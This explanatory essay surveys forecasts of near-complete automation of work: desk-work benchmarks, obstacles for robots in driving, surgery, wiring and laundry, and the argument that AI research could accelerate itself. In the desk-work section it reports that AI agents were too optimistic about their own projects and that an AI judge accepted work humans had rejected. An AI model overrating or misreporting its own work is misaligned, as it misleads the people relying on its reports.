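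The November result is less absolute than it sounds, because Hong and colleagues had already removed a simple charting task that Fable 5.1 usually got right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch retires tasks once models can do them, models will always appear to fail at everything left. The test is therefore better evidence of which parts of a researcher's job models still can't do than of how much of the job those parts make up.

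### Thousands of written tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of work than these two tests, which both use a few demanding pieces of work. The researchers selected tasks from the O\*NET database for which a language model might save a worker at least 10 percent of the time, and collected written examples of 6,648 of them. They gave each example to five of 41 models of varying age and size. People with experience of the work then gave more than 60,000 ratings from 1 to 9, based on how they thought a manager would receive the answer. A rating of 7 or more means that the manager could use the answer without edits.

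| Standard, with no edits needed | All 41 models | Best models by 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Just good enough (7 or more) | 60 percent | 88 to 97 percent |
| At least as good as an average worker (8 or more) | 49.7 percent | 85 to 96 percent |
| Better than an average worker (9) | 27 percent | 78 to 91 percent |

The averages for groups of occupations were fairly close, from 49.8 percent for legal work to 69 percent for installation, maintenance and repair. The second figure covers only written tasks, such as drafting a repair report, and not the physical work.

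The projection to 2030 assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60 percent in spring 2024 to just over 70 percent in summer 2025. Across tasks of all lengths, the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If a failure rate of 30 percent in summer 2025 halved every two and a half years, it would reach 15 percent at the start of 2028 and 7.5 percent by mid-2030. Mertens and colleagues call the projection an upper bound because computing power or algorithms may improve more slowly. But progress could also be faster, because their data end before most of the rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index.

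In 2025 the two tests produced very different results for similar models. The length of the work explains little of this, since most of the O\*NET examples take a person between one and ten hours, not far below the freelance median. A likelier reason is that the tests required different kinds of output. Language models are well suited to writing answers on familiar subjects, while freelance clients want products such as a working game or a set of matching drawings. The O\*NET raters also had no professional's version to compare with the model's, which makes it easier to rate generously.

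OpenAI's GDPval compares AI work with human work in 44 occupations. Mazeika and colleagues describe its 2025 results as close to human parity on tasks that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web. But at about the same time, AI agents were failing at least 97 percent of whole freelance projects.

### Twenty steps at 95 percent

One reason for such gaps is that a whole project can fail through a single bad step. Take an estimator who prices the wiring of a new school. The work might have twenty steps, such as counting the sockets on each floor, looking up the price of cable and adding the hours of labor, and most of them use figures from earlier ones. Suppose an AI system gets each step right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent. The chance that all twenty are right is

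0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A test that graded the steps separately would score the system at 95 percent, but the firm would get a correct price only about one time in three. To get the whole estimate right 95 percent of the time, the system would need to get each step right about 99.7 percent of the time.

A construction estimator also visits sites, negotiates with suppliers and defends prices to builders, so an AI system that produced perfect estimates would still do only part of the job. Existing data science tests also mostly measured parts of projects, so Hughes and Alexander (2026) built a test of 40 complete projects in *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*. Most recent models did well on the structured tasks, but models varied considerably in how well they could complete whole projects.

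The obvious reply is that agents, like people, can check their work and try again. Let *p* be the chance of getting a step right and *c* the share of errors that a check catches. If the agent redoes a step once whenever it catches an error, and never spoils a correct one, the chance of ending with the right answer becomes

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *p*

If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and a check catches 80 percent of its errors and lets it retry those steps once, its success rate per step rises to 98.8 percent. It then gets twenty steps in a row right 79 percent of the time. That figure falls to 59 percent if the check catches only half the errors, and to 36 percent, the same as with no check, if it catches none.

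There is good evidence that reviewing and correcting work helps AI systems complete projects. The Center for AI Safety added a second agent that reviewed each project as a demanding client would and sent it back until it was satisfied or the money ran out, and this improved the results. More surprisingly, AI systems do almost as well on long projects as on short ones. If a system succeeds on 60 percent of tasks, and a task ten times as long consists of ten such tasks that must all succeed independently, its success rate on the longer task should be 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 percent. Mertens and colleagues found a drop to only about 53 percent. On the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall with length at all.

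So the chain of steps is a poor description of much desk work, perhaps because longer work often isn't just more steps of the same kind. The Center for AI Safety observes that current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet can't transcribe a piece of music that a skilled musician would write down quickly. In programming, however, longer work is harder for AI, so researchers use task length to measure progress there.

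But an agent can correct only the errors it notices, so more rounds of checking will not help if it keeps approving the same flawed work. The Center for AI Safety had added its reviewing agent because the agents doing the work tended to be too optimistic about their own results. The center also built an AI judge to replace its human ones and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models were right overall. The AI judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges had passed 6.25 percent. Even if it passed everything the humans did, about two thirds of the work it accepted was work they had rejected.

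### How far this is from 90 percent

Near-complete automation of desk work would require machines to do at least 90 percent of it. Present systems are clearly short of that, since Fable 5.2 fails more than half of the projects in the index, which were chosen to be self-contained. It is much less clear how long the rest will take. In thirteen months, the best success rate on the index rose from about 2.5 percent to about 41 percent, a 27-fold increase in the odds of success. If the odds kept multiplying at that rate, the best model would pass 90 percent around September 2027 and 99 percent by mid-2028.

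That calculation uses only two points, and progress between them was uneven. Fable 5.1 completed only five more projects than Fable 5, and then Fable 5.2 added 56. AI systems may also keep failing some of the remaining projects for the same reason, such as needing a good ear or quick reactions in a game. Still, the slower trend in the O\*NET study also reaches about 90 percent by 2030, at least for written tasks and the lowest acceptable standard.

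The expert panel, by contrast, gave 2050 as its middle date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. The trend and the panel's date can both be right, because the panel set a much higher bar. An agent passes the index by matching one freelancer whose work a client accepted, while the panel's definition requires it to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every desk occupation. If both are right, AI will need another twenty years or so to meet this higher standard and do the work that the tests leave out. Someone who thinks dealing with clients and colleagues takes mostly the same skill as the tested work will expect a much shorter wait.

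The tests may also understate what is feasible by Grace and colleagues' standard, which gives a well-resourced lab a year to prepare a machine for a task. The index and Epoch's test mostly measure how general-purpose models handle unfamiliar jobs. No lab spent a year preparing a system to design rings or draw Epoch's charts, and a system prepared that way might complete projects that Fable 5.2 fails.

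To show whether it can look after a client for years, an AI system would have to hold a job for many months, answer to the same customers and colleagues as a person would, and deal with the consequences of its own earlier work. Better preparation or a higher score on the index would not settle the question.

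## Physical work: driving, surgery, building and housework

Much of the world's paid work is physical and would remain even if an AI system could hold a desk job for years. In May 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 152 million employees in the United States. Around 60 million, or 39 percent, worked in mainly physical occupational groups: transport and warehousing, food preparation, factory production, healthcare support, construction, repair, cleaning and farming. This is a low estimate because nurses, surgeons, hairdressers and shop assistants are in other groups. The share is higher in poorer countries, since about a quarter of the world's workers are in agriculture.

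Machines that could do every job except these physical ones would cover about 61 percent of American jobs. Near-complete automation therefore depends on robots, however good AI becomes at desk work.

Many recent definitions of AGI leave out robotics. The definitions from the Forecasting Research Institute and Mollick cover only desk work. *Levels of AGI* (2024), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also doesn't require physical abilities, partly because they lag behind mental ones. Such definitions are sensible for tracking software, but a predicted date for AGI in this sense, unlike one for HLMI, is not a prediction of when all work could be automated.

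### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could play checkers or take intelligence tests as well as adults, but could not see and move as well as a one-year-old. This observation, now known as Moravec's paradox, still roughly holds. In 2026 AI proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Yet *Robotics and Embodied Intelligence*, a review by GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate new science, lists folding clothes among the tasks that are effortless for people and difficult for robots.

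Moravec's explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined those skills so thoroughly that people do not notice how hard they are. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people find it difficult because they are not very good at it.

A newer explanation is that people have written down an enormous amount of their reasoning and almost none of their movements, so machines have had much more data for learning to reason than for learning to move. Both explanations can be true, but robots will improve slowly whatever engineers do if movement is hard in itself, whereas progress could speed up once somebody collects enough data if the problem is mostly a lack of it.

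AI researchers seem to have given the paradox little weight. Respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues expected a robot to wire a new house before AI could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but AI solved such a problem first.

### What holds robots back

Developers have far less data for training robots than for training language models. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens of text, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute without a break roughly 85,000 years to read. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist AI said that it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation, or about 31 years, which is an unusually large collection. The ratio of nearly 3,000 to one is only a rough guide, because an hour of handling objects is not equivalent to an hour of reading. But developers cannot download the robot data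 they lack, and according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, a robot needs an immense amount of training data to do each new task safely.

Physical work is harder to automate because it relies on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light touch. The physiologist Roland Johansson filmed a woman lighting a match before and after he numbed her fingertips. With numb fingers she took about four times as long, although she could still see and her muscles still worked. Many robots have little more sense of touch than she did then, and video of people working does not record how hard they press.

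Then there is reliability. A chatbot that makes a mistake can try again, but a robot may already have dropped the patient. Rare failures also take a great deal of testing to rule out. Kalra and Paddock worked out how much for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report. If a car kills someone on average *r* times per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is approximately

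P(no deaths) = e^(−*rn*)

American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have a 5 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A company's cars would therefore need to drive that far without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

Hardware is expensive and wears out. GESDA's *Robotic hardware* adds that prices are falling, but that motors and onboard computers use so much power that they severely limit a mobile robot's running time. How long a robot's parts last can matter more than its price. In an invented example, a $20,000 robot that works for 10,000 hours costs $2 an hour, far below an electrician's wage. If its hands cost $5,000 a pair and wear out every 500 hours, they add another $10 an hour.

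Finally, surroundings vary. Factories avoid this problem by bringing the same part to the same place every time, which nobody can do in a family kitchen. Warehouses vary more than factories but less than kitchens. According to The Robot Report (2026), Amazon's Blue Jay robot, introduced in 2025, can handle 75 percent of the company's items inside a warehouse, leaving a quarter for people or other machines.

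These obstacles affect some jobs more than others. Wiring a house involves nearly all of them, while a self-driving car hardly needs a sense of touch, a surgical robot works in a small, brightly lit area, and a laundry robot can drop clothes without hurting anyone.

| Work | Even-chance year, 2016 survey | Even-chance year, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver (whole occupation) | 2027 | Mid-2030s |
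| Surgeon (whole occupation) | 2053 | After 2053 |
| Wiring a new house (task) | Not asked | Between 2033 and 2047 |
| Folding laundry (task) | About the start of 2022 | By 2033 |

### Truck and taxi driving

Driving has the best safety evidence of any physical job. Waymo, Google's sister company, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared 56.7 million of Waymo's driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with human driving on similar roads. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for Waymo, but companies must report such crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check the counts. Waymo's later figures, which cover 127 million miles up to September 2025, show 91 percent fewer of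 the most serious crashes.

This is strong evidence that a machine can drive more safely than people in those cities, but the cars have also made mistakes that a competent driver would avoid. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The cars can also request advice from remote staff in confusing situations, whereas the survey's definition requires machines to work unaided.

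The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is less impressed. A Waymo once left him somewhere other than his house, despite more than 20 minutes on the phone with customer support. He also points out that Waymo's fleet is tiny compared with the number of cars in San Francisco, and that scaling a service up is far harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. The failed journey is fair evidence about the cars' capability, but the size of the fleet mostly reflects adoption.

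The expert panel still expects driverless ride-hailing to grow quickly. In the first report on the panel, by Murphy and colleagues, the median forecast, which also concerns adoption, was that driverless cars would make about 20 percent of American ride-hailing trips by 2030.

Self-driving trucks are further behind than self-driving cars. In spring 2025 the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with no one driving. Within weeks, at the request of the truck's manufacturer, it put an observer in the driver's seat who was not supposed to drive. Motorways have no pedestrians, but a loaded truck takes much longer to stop than a car, so its sensors must detect hazards further ahead.

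Truck drivers also do more than drive. They inspect the vehicle, secure the load, fit snow chains, deal with warehouse staff and put out warning triangles after a breakdown. Taxi drivers help passengers who cannot get into the car by themselves. Some of this work could move to depot staff, but people would still do it.

The 2016 survey's date of 2027 now looks somewhat early for the whole occupation of truck driving, but not absurd. By 2023 respondents had moved the date to the mid-2030s. Excitement about chatbots had little effect on this forecast, which barely changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved much earlier.

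### Surgery

Hospitals have used surgical robots for decades, but most don't replace the surgeon, who controls every movement of the instruments from a console.

The best published example of a robot performing surgery on its own is SRT-H, a system from Johns Hopkins University. Kim and colleagues (2025, *Science Robotics*) trained it on recordings of people performing surgery and written descriptions of each step. The robot then carried out one 17-step phase of a gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting a duct and an artery. It completed the phase on all eight pig gallbladders, none of which were in its training data, and corrected its own mistakes, but it was slower than a surgeon.

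The gallbladders had already been removed from the pigs, so the robot did not have to cope with bleeding or breathing, and a slipped clip could not have killed anyone. It succeeded in all eight operations, but a robot that succeeds 69 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of doing the same (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). At 95 percent confidence, the trial therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of up to 31 percent. Surgeons injure the bile duct in roughly 3 of every 1,000 gallbladder removals. To show with the same confidence that a robot does no worse, researchers would need about 1,000 operations in a row without such an injury.

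In 2022 Saeidi and colleagues reported that an earlier robot from the same university had stitched together the cut ends of the small intestine in living pigs, with little human help. Together the two robots have performed difficult parts of two operations, but a surgeon has to know many operations, decide whether a patient needs one, notice unusual anatomy and change the plan when something starts to bleed.

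The survey forecast is therefore plausible but hard to test. In 2016, respondents to a survey by Grace and colleagues gave an even chance that surgeons' work could be automated by 2053, and those educated in Asia expected this 15 years sooner than those educated in Europe. The date from the 2023 survey was later than the 2016 one but earlier than the 2022 one. If the forecast is right, a few impressive trials on pigs are about what one would expect to see almost three decades ahead.

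### Wiring a house

Respondents in 2023 gave an even chance of a robot wiring a new home at some point between 2033 and 2047. The 2016 survey did not include the question.

Published demonstrations cover only parts of the job. Commercial robots can lay bricks, frame houses and move heavy items, according to the Stanford review. The toolmaker Hilti sells a machine that drills ceiling holes, including those for electrical fittings, at positions marked on a digital plan, but a worker steers it around the site. In a Berkeley laboratory, Luo and colleagues (2023) taught a robot arm to thread a cable through a row of clips. This is closer to an electrician's work, and it is hard because a cable bends differently every time the robot picks it up. But the clips sat on a board in front of the arm, while an electrician may have to run cable through a dark wall cavity behind a water pipe.

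Engineers might avoid much of this difficulty by changing how people build houses. A factory can put cables into wall panels on a bench, where a robot can reach them, leaving only the connections to make on site. It is debatable whether this counts as wiring a new home under the survey's wording, but it would remove a lot of electricians' work.

It would not help with houses that already exist, where a robot would have to climb into a loft, move boxes and work out what an earlier owner did to the wiring. A robot that could wire new houses by 2040 might still be many years from rewiring old ones. Wiring mistakes are also harder to catch than mistakes in surgery or driving, because a loose connection can pass inspection and start a fire years later.

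### Folding laundry

Researchers were most clearly too optimistic about laundry. The survey milestone is to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee. The 2016 respondents gave this milestone an even chance of being met within 5.6 years, or by about the start of 2022.

Robots could already fold laundry, but very slowly. In 2010 Maitin-Shepard and colleagues at Berkeley had a robot fold 50 towels it had not seen before, and it folded all of them, taking about 25 minutes per towel. In 2022 *SpeedFolding*, by Avigal and colleagues, reported 30 to 40 garments an hour with a 93 percent success rate. That is much faster, but a shop employee still folds a garment in a fraction of the two minutes the robot can take.

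Newer robots can also cope with unfamiliar clothes and rooms. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence published a paper on π\*0.6, a model that learns from demonstrations, people's corrections and its own attempts. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The model folded laundry in real homes. The 2023 forecast of at least an even chance of reaching the milestone by 2033 therefore looks reasonable and may be too cautious.

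Folding is a small part of housework, and an even smaller part of a shop assistant's job. The Star's *Robots could soon be able to take care of these household tasks* (2023) describes a study in which AI experts estimated that robots could do an average of 39 percent of the work in 17 household tasks by 2033. Most of the experts expected robots to be able to handle grocery shopping, though perhaps mainly because groceries can be ordered online.

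Companies have begun to sell robots for general housework. The Robot Report notes that few home robots other than vacuum cleaners had succeeded before, and that 1X Technologies planned to deliver its humanoid, NEO, to American homes during 2026 for about $20,000 each. An employee can control NEO remotely if it has not learned a chore, so a finished chore does not prove that the robot did it unaided.

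### Will robots improve as language models did?

The newest robots run on general models that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. Developers hope these models will improve with more data as predictably as language models did. There is some evidence for this. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, found that a robot's performance in unfamiliar places rose steadily with the number of places and objects in its training data. The data four people collected in one afternoon was enough for a robot to succeed about 90 percent of the time on each of two simple tasks in new surroundings. Physical Intelligence found something similar when it trained a cleaning robot in about 100 homes and tested it in new ones.

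Some industry leaders are more optimistic. The World Economic Forum's *The hardest advances in robotics are behind us* (2026) reports general agreement among speakers at Davos that the core technical groundwork is largely complete, though many of those speakers sell robots. The article also makes a large exception for homes, which it says will require further advances.

Sceptics think the comparison with language fails. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) expects robots in real use to remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036. He argues that language models had the right data from the start because they learned from text and produce text, while robots are learning about touch from videos that contain no touch data. More data also cannot improve a robot's hardware, and GESDA expects the major breakthroughs in robotic hardware to take another 15 years.

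The optimists' own results also show how far there is to go. Suppose that a robot's failure rate falls with the number of places *N* in its training data according to a power law:

failure rate = *a* / *N*^*b*

If *b* is 0.5 and 32 places bring failures down to 10 percent, getting them down to 0.1 percent would take 10,000 times as many places, or 320,000. The value of *b* is a guess, and better methods could change it. But the last part of the curve is what matters commercially, because people would buy a robot that breaks one plate in a thousand but not one that breaks one in ten.

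The most plausible way to get so much data is to have robots collect it while they work. A fleet of 100,000 robots working 20 hours a day would record about 730 million hours in a year, close to the time it would take a person to read Llama 3's training text. Tesla and Waymo have used their cars to collect data this way. But people will buy 100,000 robots only if the robots are already useful, or if remote operators make up for what the robots cannot do.

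Cheap hardware would help, and forecasters expect it. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 112 people together gave a 74 percent chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video will be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*). Learning some tasks from video is a much lower standard than doing a trade, but it might be enough to get the first large fleets of robots into homes and warehouses.

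Even if robots suddenly became much more capable, they would take time to spread. Denain and Rivière point out in *How fast could robot production scale up?* that people can copy software almost instantly, while factories have to build every robot from parts. That would delay adoption, but automating physical work would be feasible even if only a few hundred such robots existed and several billion people were still doing the work.

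## From superhuman research systems to automating the rest

People do the research behind today's robots and the models that control them. If AI systems could do that research better than the best people, they could also work on the obstacles to automating jobs such as an electrician's. Near-complete automation would then be plausible even though nobody today knows how to automate all the remaining occupations.

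In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, wrote that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Salvaggio (2026) quotes the passage in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* and treats the idea of an intelligence explosion as speculation attached to a commercial boom.

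### The argument, step by step

A superhuman system outperforms the best people at the work in question. The argument begins with systems that are superhuman at AI research:

1. AI systems become better than the best people at AI research.
2. Companies make many copies of these systems and run them faster than people can think.
3. The copies develop better AI, which does the next round of research faster still.
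4. The resulting systems are also superhuman in other sciences and in engineering.
5. They work out how to automate each remaining occupation and design any robots it needs.

The first step assumes that developers can train judgement about research as well as skill at coding.

The second depends on having enough chips. A person takes more than twenty years to become a researcher, but an engineer can copy a trained model in minutes. Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies, each working five times as fast as a person, for 168 hours a week instead of 40. They would do the work of 2.1 million people, or about 2,200 researchers for each of the 950 occupations that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues reviewed. The step also assumes that the copies don't all have the same ideas, since a million identical researchers may discover much less than a million different ones.

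The third step assumes that AI speeds up research by more than research gets harder. Suppose each generation of AI does research *s* times as fast as the one before, but the next improvement takes *d* times as much work, because researchers have already found the easy ones. Each generation then takes *d*/*s* times as long as the last. If the first takes *T* months and *d* is smaller than *s*, the time for all of them together is

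*T* + *T*(*d*/*s*) + *T*(*d*/*s*)² + … = *T* / (1 − *d*/*s*)

If *T* is 12, *s* is 2 and *d* is 1.5, the generations take 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on, and the total never exceeds 48 months. Physical limits would stop the process at some point, but AI would reach them within four years. If *d* is 3 instead, the generations take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows even though the researchers keep getting faster. Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because the outcome depends on *d* and *s*, which nobody can work out without evidence.

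The fourth step assumes that skill at AI research carries over to other subjects, and the fifth assumes that the systems can get the information and run the physical tests that each job requires.

Feasibility doesn't depend on the third step. If the feedback loop failed, millions of superhuman researchers working at a steady pace could still automate the remaining jobs, but it would take longer. Someone can therefore reject the idea of an intelligence explosion and still expect near-complete automation.

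### Even odds, in the 2023 survey

Grace and colleagues asked their respondents about the feedback loop directly. They described an argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument an "even chance" of being broadly correct, which the questionnaire defined as 41 to 60 percent. They also asked what would happen after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI):

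| Development | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster technological progress worldwide | 20 percent | 80 percent |
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions | 10 percent | 60 percent |

These medians have stayed the same since 2016, except for one that rose from 50 to 60 percent. The typical respondent took the argument seriously but expected the process to take decades.

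The questions don't test the whole argument because they cover only the period after HLMI, when machines can already do every job, so the answers are about how far AI would surpass people. Nobody asked how long the remaining jobs would last after AI took over research. In 2016, respondents educated in Europe and North America predicted that AI researchers' work would be automated 45 to 51 years before all labor, which hints that they did not expect superhuman research systems to automate everything else quickly.

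### Why company staff and academics disagree

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about the reasons for their views. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. Company staff mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw large obstacles that would require new ideas. Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the premise that AI could improve itself in this way.

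Seventeen of the researchers described much the same sequence, in which AI masters coding, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole projects. One company researcher thought a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning research. A researcher who had left one of the companies said people inside them remember that the objections raised two and four years earlier turned out to be false.

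The academics' main doubt was about research ideas. A PhD student argued that nobody can tell in advance which idea will change a field, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to judge. Most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Fifteen of the 25, including people on both sides, distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was recognising which ideas are good, since a model can easily produce thousands.

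The split wasn't absolute. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, which he described as a huge search through the choices that affect a model's performance. The sceptical student expected AI to find much more efficient ways of training models within a year or two.

People on each side also had explanations for the other's views. Academics work in a field with a history of broken promises, and their reviewers reward criticism. One academic said that a researcher who brings up the possibility of an intelligence explosion risks being taken for "a bit of a crackpot". Believers tend to leave universities for AI companies, which have investors to impress. These explanations may all be true, but they don't show who is right.

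The counts are not estimates of opinion among AI researchers as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, chosen partly through personal contacts and partly for their writing on the subject, and only 25 agreed to take part. Field alone developed the categories for the analysis, and an AI model sorted participants into some of them.

### From fifty minutes to 27 hours

Several interviewees said they would judge progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, had introduced a measure of this called the 50 percent time horizon. It is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. It does not measure how long the model itself works, which may be a few minutes.

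To calculate it, METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. If a task takes a person time *t*, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the fitted curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*]

where *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. If *β* were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person 6.75 hours, and 90 percent of the time on three-hour ones.

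In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. One company researcher told Field and colleagues in 2025 that the important threshold was 40 hours, a working week, which was perhaps five doublings away. He assumed four months per doubling and so expected it in spring 2027. The November figures would put it around January 2027, and a horizon of 2,000 hours, a working year, in autumn 2028 if the pace held.

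Horizon estimates are imprecise, especially for the longest tasks, because there are few of them and METR often has to guess how long a person would take, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Early in 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error shifts a forecast date by only about four months.

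The difficulty of multiplying AI's time horizon by a given factor also depends on the starting point. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The early part of the trend may overstate AI's progress, but the recent doublings were mostly in the harder range.

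A more serious weakness is that most of the tasks have answers a computer can check. METR has begun to test judgement too, and AI does much worse on those tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

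Measurements from inside the companies are also less favorable. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Other people made those extrapolations from general benchmark scores, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation rather than from METR's measurements. A factor of 33 is also only about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at the current pace. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated horizons between June and October, and if that continues, the lag will get longer.

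No one knows what time horizon would be enough, either. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had used time horizons to forecast the automation of coding, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* they called this uncertainty a huge weakness of the method. They were not sure that any finite horizon would correspond to a system that could replace a company's programmers.

### How much AI research AI already does

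Anthropic claimed in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software, according to Salvaggio. Most of the interviewees expected AI to master coding before other parts of research, so the figure is little evidence that Claude can judge which research is worth doing.

Doing more of the work is also different from speeding it up. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment compared two AI assistants, so the speed-up over working without AI could be larger. But most research goals are harder to measure than running time.

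METR estimated in November that Anthropic as a whole was making progress about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025 and adds that METR had observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

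Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Salvaggio points out that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR was free to state its main conclusions, so the redactions don't mean that Anthropic wrote those conclusions. Still, the estimate of a twofold speed-up, with a range from 1.3 to 3, is rough and comes from one company in an unusual year.

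The important question is whether the acceleration will cause further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if it does, what she calls a "naive" extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In terms of the earlier formula, METR may have measured the speed-up from recent models, but a single measurement is little evidence of how much harder the next improvements will be.

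### A forecast for 2027

METR's report persuaded some well-known forecasters to bring their dates forward, including the AI Futures Project, a small group that published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development that year. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They mean roughly a system that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

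Three months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, who predicted the earliest dates in the group, had given the superhuman researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The group's model had assigned less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration that METR then reported. They put the part due to AI at 1.7 times the historical pace, which follows from attributing 80 percent of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7).

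| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's own model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in models' research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's speed-up of research, relative to its general ability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated research | Late 2027 |
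| Extending the speed-up that company staff report | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree closely, but they are not independent, because most extend a trend from the same few months and several rely on data from Anthropic. If something unusual happened at Anthropic in 2026, it would bring all these dates forward. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions. They had not worked out why their earlier model was wrong.

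Lifland and Kokotajlo have a better record than most people who make such early forecasts. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. They had overestimated the speed of progress, but their error was small compared with the survey respondents' 28-year error in mathematics. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, is more suspicious of the mood behind such forecasts. He argues that the culture of the leading companies and of San Francisco amplifies any worry about AI, and that the main dangers people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on schedule.

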